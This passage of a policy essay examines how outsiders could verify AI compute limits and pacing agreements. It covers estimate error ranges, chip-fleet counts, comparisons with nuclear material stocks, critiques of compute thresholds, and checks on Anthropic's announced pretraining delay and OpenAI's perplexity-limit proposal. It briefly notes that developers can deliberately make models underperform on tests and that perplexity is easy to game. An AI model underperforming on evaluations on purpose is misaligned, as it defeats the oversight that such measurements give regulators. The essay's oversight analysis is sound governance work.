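The table converts errors in estimates of training compute into months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. Its third column gives the smallest violation that outsiders could be sure of detecting if an agreement capped the compute used in any one training run.

| Range factor | Equivalent growth | Smallest violation sure to be detected | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
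| 1.3 | 2 months | 1.7 times the limit | 4 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 4 times | 10 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 9 times | 16 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 100 times | 34 months |

Outsiders must avoid false accusations, so they can be certain of catching only large violations. With a range factor of 3, an estimate might be three times too high, so they could allege a violation only if their estimate was more than three times the limit. An estimate might also be three times too low, so only a run above nine times the limit would be certain to trigger an accusation. Many smaller violations would also be detected, but a developer could hope to get away with them.

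Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, so a factor of 3 equals 7 to 10 months of growth.

A cap on training compute would also be harder to check than a reporting threshold. If developers want to train the largest models they legally can, their runs will cluster just below the cap, where it is hardest to tell compliance from a small violation using outside estimates.

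Estimates of chip fleets are more useful for checking an agreement than estimates of the compute in a single training run. A range factor of 1.3, close to that for OpenAI's fleet, corresponds to less than three months of growth in world computing capacity. An agreement could therefore limit the number of chips more reliably. This would limit the compute in a single run only loosely, though, because final training runs use a small share of research computing and a developer could increase that share.

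Fissile stocks change much more slowly. Glaser and Mian put world HEU in 2010 at about 1,270 tonnes, plus 208 tonnes awaiting dilution. By the start of 2025 the total was about 1,240 tonnes, an average decline of just over 1% a year. An estimate of Russian HEU with an 18% error can therefore remain useful for a decade. North Korea is an exception because its stock is small and its capacity is growing. VERTIC estimates that it could now produce 375 kilograms of HEU a year. At that rate, it would take only about four years to produce the difference between the high and low estimates of its stock.

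### Whether compute is a good thing to limit

Compute limits appeal to their supporters because training requires physical equipment. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to detect and count than data or algorithms, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Erben and colleagues add that developers know before training starts roughly how much compute they will use. Regulators can't test a model's abilities until it exists, and a developer can deliberately make it do badly on the tests.

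In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would go further than outside estimates. As Erben and colleagues summarize it, chips would record what they computed, inspectors would regularly examine the records, and governments would track chips from the factory so that owners couldn't hide them. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this could be very effective, but that the necessary technology wasn't available and that governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers would have to cooperate.

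In 2024, Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds on the grounds that the relationship between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Hooker also argued that the thresholds leave out training data quality and improvements in method, and that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification.

Better training methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed fell to a third of the previous year's amount every year, a model equivalent to one that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10²⁵ FLOP after 25 months. Outsiders could estimate that model's compute exactly and still have no warning that it had reached the same level of ability.

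Erben and colleagues respond that a threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not a fixed level of ability, and that regulators should raise it as training grows. They add that the European Union can use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold. This answer suits a law that decides which developers must report to a regulator. It is less convincing for an agreement meant to prevent or delay a dangerous ability, because a smaller developer might reach the same ability later with better methods.

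They acknowledge that compute thresholds would fail if developers could greatly improve existing models with little further training, but saw no sign of this in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 gives some reason for doubt, because DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model with only about 5% more chip-hours. The thresholds would not have distinguished the two models. But R1 still depended on V3's pretraining, which used much more compute, so a limit on pretraining could have constrained both.

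In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. Because this goal is defined by capability instead of compute, an outsider would have to estimate a training run's compute and then how much capability the developer had gained from it, and the second step adds its own error.

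### Could outsiders confirm a delay?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to other work, including alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

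The six-week delay is much too short for outsiders to confirm from estimates of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by only about 20% in six weeks, which is less than the 30% error the European Commission allows developers in estimating their own runs. Counting Anthropic's chips wouldn't confirm the delay either, because the range factor for its fleet is 1.43.

Watching Anthropic's data centers wouldn't help much in checking its delay, which applies to pretraining rather than all of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). A run on 100,000 H100s would draw about 145 megawatts, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the company's power at the end of 2025. If Anthropic used those chips for experiments or for its customers instead, the cooling equipment would look the same from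 above. A production reactor is much easier to check this way because it stops giving off large amounts of heat after it shuts down. IPFM suggested that Israel could signal the end of its buildup by shutting down Dimona.

The date of the next model's release would be weak evidence too, since technical problems can delay a release and a shorter training run can bring it forward. In practice, the public has to rely on Anthropic's word, and on its employees to speak up if what it says is false. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic most of its chips, could look for a large pretraining job in their records. But both have invested in Anthropic, and neither has a public duty to report what it finds.

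When Anthropic floated a coordinated slowdown, it said all the leading companies would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in an interview with Fortune (2026). A rule announced in advance would be easier to check than a voluntary delay, because inspectors could record which chips were running what before the rule took effect.

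OpenAI proposed a different measure on the same day as Amodei's announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on a series of limits, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight on average (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8.

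An inspector with access to a finished model could remeasure its perplexity but not the compute used to train it. The inspector would need an agreed text that the model hadn't seen in training, and assurance that the company had supplied its best model. Outsiders without access to the model's probabilities couldn't measure its perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. That would shift more of the training into the stage where outside compute estimates have so far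 been least accurate.
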